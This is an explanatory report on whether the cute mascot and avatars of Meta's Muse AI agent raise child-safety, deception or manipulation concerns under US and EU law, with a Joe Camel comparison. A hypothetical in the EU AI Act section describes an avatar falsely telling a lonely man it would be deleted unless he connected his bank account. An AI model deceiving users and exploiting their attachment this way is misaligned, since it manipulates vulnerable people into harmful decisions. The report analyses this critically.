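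Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested three talking AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and rated the overall risk of such toys "Unacceptable" because of dangers to children's development, privacy, safety and attachments. Those toys are for young children, though, so the findings apply to the Charm only if children use it.

Age labels on toys can also be unreliable. In November, a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. According to Fairplay's *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (2026), many listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18. Meta has been more consistent about Muse's age limit. The coalition wants shops to remove chatbot toys that companies market to children under 16 or that are "likely to be used by" them. Under that standard, a seller's stated age limit would not be enough to keep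 a toy on sale.

### Age checks and evidence of use

Meta's answer to the worry about children is that Muse is for adults, but this protects children only if Meta can tell who is an adult. The company is expanding its AI system for estimating users' ages to the rest of the world. According to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026), if the system estimates that someone is between 13 and 17, Meta moves them to a teen account even if they signed up as an adult. This could help keep teenagers out of Muse if Meta applies the estimates there, but it wouldn't stop a child from using Muse on a parent's phone.

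Age detection is also central to the settlement Meta reached in August over teenagers' use of social media. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* that some digital rights groups oppose such checks because criminals could steal the data collected, or companies could misuse it. A stricter check on Muse would protect children better, but adults would have to give Meta more information about themselves.

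No published evidence appears to show how many children use Muse, or whether Jolly makes them want to. Some children have probably tried it, as they have most popular apps. Critics currently base their case on Jolly's appearance. Researchers could easily get better evidence by showing children pictures of the character and asking what it is for.

### Joe Camel

The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds used a cartoon camel, Joe Camel, to advertise Camel cigarettes in the United States from the late 1980s. In 1991, Paul Fischer and colleagues published a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in which 229 children aged three to six matched logos to pictures of products. About 30% of the three-year-olds matched Joe Camel to a cigarette. About 91% of the six-year-olds did, and they recognised him roughly as well as they did the Disney Channel's logo.

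The study showed that a cartoon can teach small children about an adult product even when the company says the cartoon is meant for adults. It did not show that the children wanted to smoke, since a six-year-old can recognise a cigarette and find it disgusting. Evidence about teenagers' smoking was more damaging to Reynolds.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, closed an investigation of the Joe Camel cigarette campaign in 1994 without bringing a case. In May 1997 it voted three to two to issue a complaint. The agency alleged that the campaign was an unfair practice because it encouraged children and teenagers to smoke and so endangered their health. According to the complaint, Camel became more popular among underage smokers than among adult smokers after the campaign began.

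Reynolds retired Joe Camel that July. In November 1998, the major tobacco companies agreed with 46 American states to stop using cartoons in their advertising. The FTC dropped its case in January 1999 because the agreement had achieved most of what the agency wanted. No court decided whether Joe Camel was unlawful. The case shows that the FTC may treat a cartoon as a serious threat to children, but it doesn't establish a rule against using cartoons to sell products to adults.

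Jolly resembles Joe Camel in being a cartoon on billboards for a product that children may not use. In other ways the comparison fails:

- **Harm.** Cigarettes damage people's health when they use them as intended. Muse can be useful, and its harms come mostly from mistakes, misuse and lost privacy.
- **Addiction.** A teenager who started smoking because of Joe Camel might find it hard to stop for decades. Someone can grow attached to an agent, but there is no comparable evidence that Muse is addictive.
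- **Evidence.** By 1997, researchers had spent years studying children's responses to Joe Camel and the brands that teenagers smoked. Nothing similar exists for Jolly.
- **Role.** Joe Camel appeared only in promotion and could not answer anyone. A Muse avatar can hold a conversation, remember it and ask for something the next day.

The last difference could make Muse more worrying than a cigarette advertisement, at least for a child who gets past the age limit. It also concerns the avatar, which a rule about cartoons in advertising would not cover.

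### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans commercial practices that are deceptive or unfair. These are separate tests, and meeting either one is enough to break the law. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Companies can make claims with pictures as well as words, so the ban on deception can apply to a cartoon.

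| What the FTC must show | Jolly in an advertisement | An avatar beside a request for access |
|---|---|---|
| **Deception:** a claim or omission is likely to mislead | A smile is probably too vague to count as a claim that Muse is secure | Possible, if the avatar misdescribes what Muse will be able to see |
| A consumer acting reasonably would be misled | Unlikely, since adults know what mascots are for | Depends on how clear the request is |
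| The claim is likely to affect a choice | Possible, if it helps persuade someone to install Muse | Likely, since the request concerns personal information |
| **Unfairness:** the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury | No evidence so far | Lost money could count, but the avatar would have to contribute to the loss |
| Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury | Adults can ignore the advertisement | Users can refuse access or change the avatar |
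| Benefits don't outweigh the injury | The advertisement tells people about a useful product | A clearer display could count as a benefit |

Jolly would most obviously become part of a deception case by appearing alongside a false statement. Suppose an advertisement showed Jolly guarding a locked diary above the words "Nobody at Meta can ever read this". The FTC could challenge the words because Meta hasn't yet released the version of Muse that would keep its own staff out, and the picture would reinforce them. Without the words, the picture would be harder to challenge, though it might still imply a promise of privacy.

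The unfairness test is harder to meet for adults, who can refuse to connect an account, than for children. Children may not understand what an agent does with an inbox, so a court would be less likely to accept that they could reasonably have avoided the harm. Under the deception test, the FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view, so a claim aimed at young children could be deceptive even if no sensible adult would believe it.

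The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires an online service directed to children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting their personal information. The FTC's rule lists animated characters among the signs that a service is directed to children, along with the service's subject matter, language and advertising, and evidence about its actual audience.

Muse's avatars would count towards a finding that it is directed at children. Its handling of email, calendars and payments would count against one, because few children manage these themselves. Evidence about the audience could be decisive. In its 2022 case against Epic Games, the FTC cited Fortnite's cartoonish look, but it also had evidence that many children played the game. Epic agreed to pay a $275 million penalty. If a survey found that many children were using Muse, Jolly's appearance would become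 a much bigger legal problem for Meta.

Meta can also have duties under this law if it knows that a particular user is under 13, even if Muse is for adults. The technology site Techlicious notes that the FTC accused Meta in 2023 of violating the children's privacy rule. The accusation did not involve Muse, but it gives the company a reason to be careful.

### State laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have laws on AI companions, which are chatbots that form something like a relationship with their users. Whether these laws apply to Muse depends on what counts as a companion.

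New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship. It excludes systems that companies design and market primarily to make people more efficient. Meta could argue that an agent that sorts email and buys shoes falls under that exception.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts bots that companies use only for certain practical purposes, such as customer service or productivity. The word "only" makes it harder for Meta to rely on this exemption, because an agent that remembers its user, has a name and personality and can engage in sexual role-play goes beyond those purposes.

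If the laws do apply, they don't ban cute characters and require little change to Muse's looks. Both require safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California requires a disclosure if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, but few people would mistake a character that looks like a furry egg for one. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, California also requires reminders to take breaks and measures against sexually explicit images.

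Mills (2026) says in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that both states enacted further child-safety laws on AI in October 2026. Fairplay reports that California will ban toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 from January 2027, and that members of Congress have introduced a national bill against AI chatbots in children's toys. The Charm probably isn't a toy for under-16s, since Meta sells it for use with an adult service, but advertising it like a Tamagotchi would weaken that defence.

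### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Muse has also had to comply with European law since Meta launched it in the EU. The EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses of AI since February 2025, and a company that breaks the prohibitions can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain kinds of manipulation. A violation has to meet all of these conditions:

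1. **An AI system uses the technique.** A drawing of Jolly on a billboard is not an AI system, so the advertisement is probably outside the ban. An avatar that is part of Muse could be covered.
2. **The technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.** A user can see a cute avatar, so it isn't subliminal merely because its effect is hard to notice. A regulator would need evidence that it worked as manipulation or deception rather than decoration.
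3. **Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.** A clear request for access makes this harder to show, and so does a user like Victoria Song, who noticed the avatar's appeal.
4. **It leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made.** Here a regulator would need the kind of comparison between a cute avatar and a plain icon that nobody has yet published.
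5. **The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.** The wrong shoes would not qualify. Losing one's savings could.

As a mascot, Jolly seems not to meet the first condition, and an ordinary Muse avatar would probably not meet several of the others. The Act's introductory text also says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

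Suppose an avatar falsely told a lonely man that Meta would delete it unless he connected his bank account. He connected the account, a criminal exploited a flaw in the agent, and he lost his savings. The avatar would have lied to him and used his attachment to it to change his decision. Meta could still dispute whether the manipulation made the loss reasonably likely, but the case would be far stronger than one based on a character's cute features, such as rosy cheeks.

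Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This would be the more natural rule to apply if Muse were manipulating children, but having a mascot whose appearance children like would not by itself break it.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

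Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm, so an avatar that cried whenever someone refused access would be easier to challenge under Article 25.

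Article 25 applies only to online platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, which store information for users and disseminate it to the public. Muse mostly works privately for one person, so it may not qualify, though a feature that published users' chats could change that. But if Instagram kept interrupting people with a pleading Jolly until they installed Muse, Article 25 could apply to Instagram's interface even if it didn't apply to Muse.

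Article 25 also doesn't cover practices that already fall under the EU's data protection law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and many complaints about Jolly would fall under those laws. The directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. If a practice foreseeably affects a group especially vulnerable because of its age, regulators can judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. The directive also bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or persuade their parents to buy it. It would be a clear violation for Jolly to tell children to ask for a Charm at Christmas, but not for Jolly to wear headphones.

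The European Commission wants to fill gaps in these rules with a Digital Fairness Act, which would address deceptive patterns, addictive design and other problems in consumer law. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text, so the act imposes no duties on Meta yet.

### What regulators have done

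No regulator appears to have brought a case or opened an inquiry about an AI agent's mascot. The closest thing is an FTC inquiry into AI companions, which began a year before Jolly appeared. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) discusses the agency's orders for information from companies that offer such products. Meta and OpenAI were among the recipients. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

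Another commissioner, Mark Meador, was concerned about what the chatbots said. He cited news reports that Meta's internal guidance had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A character's looks could make such a conversation more appealing to a child, but a regulator would have good reason to address what the chatbot says first.

States have gone further than the FTC. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, with many allegations like those Meta had recently settled. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. If that argument succeeds, lawyers could use it against other companies over their agents, and might cite a friendly mascot as evidence of the impression a company was trying to create.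 They would still need to show that the impression was false.
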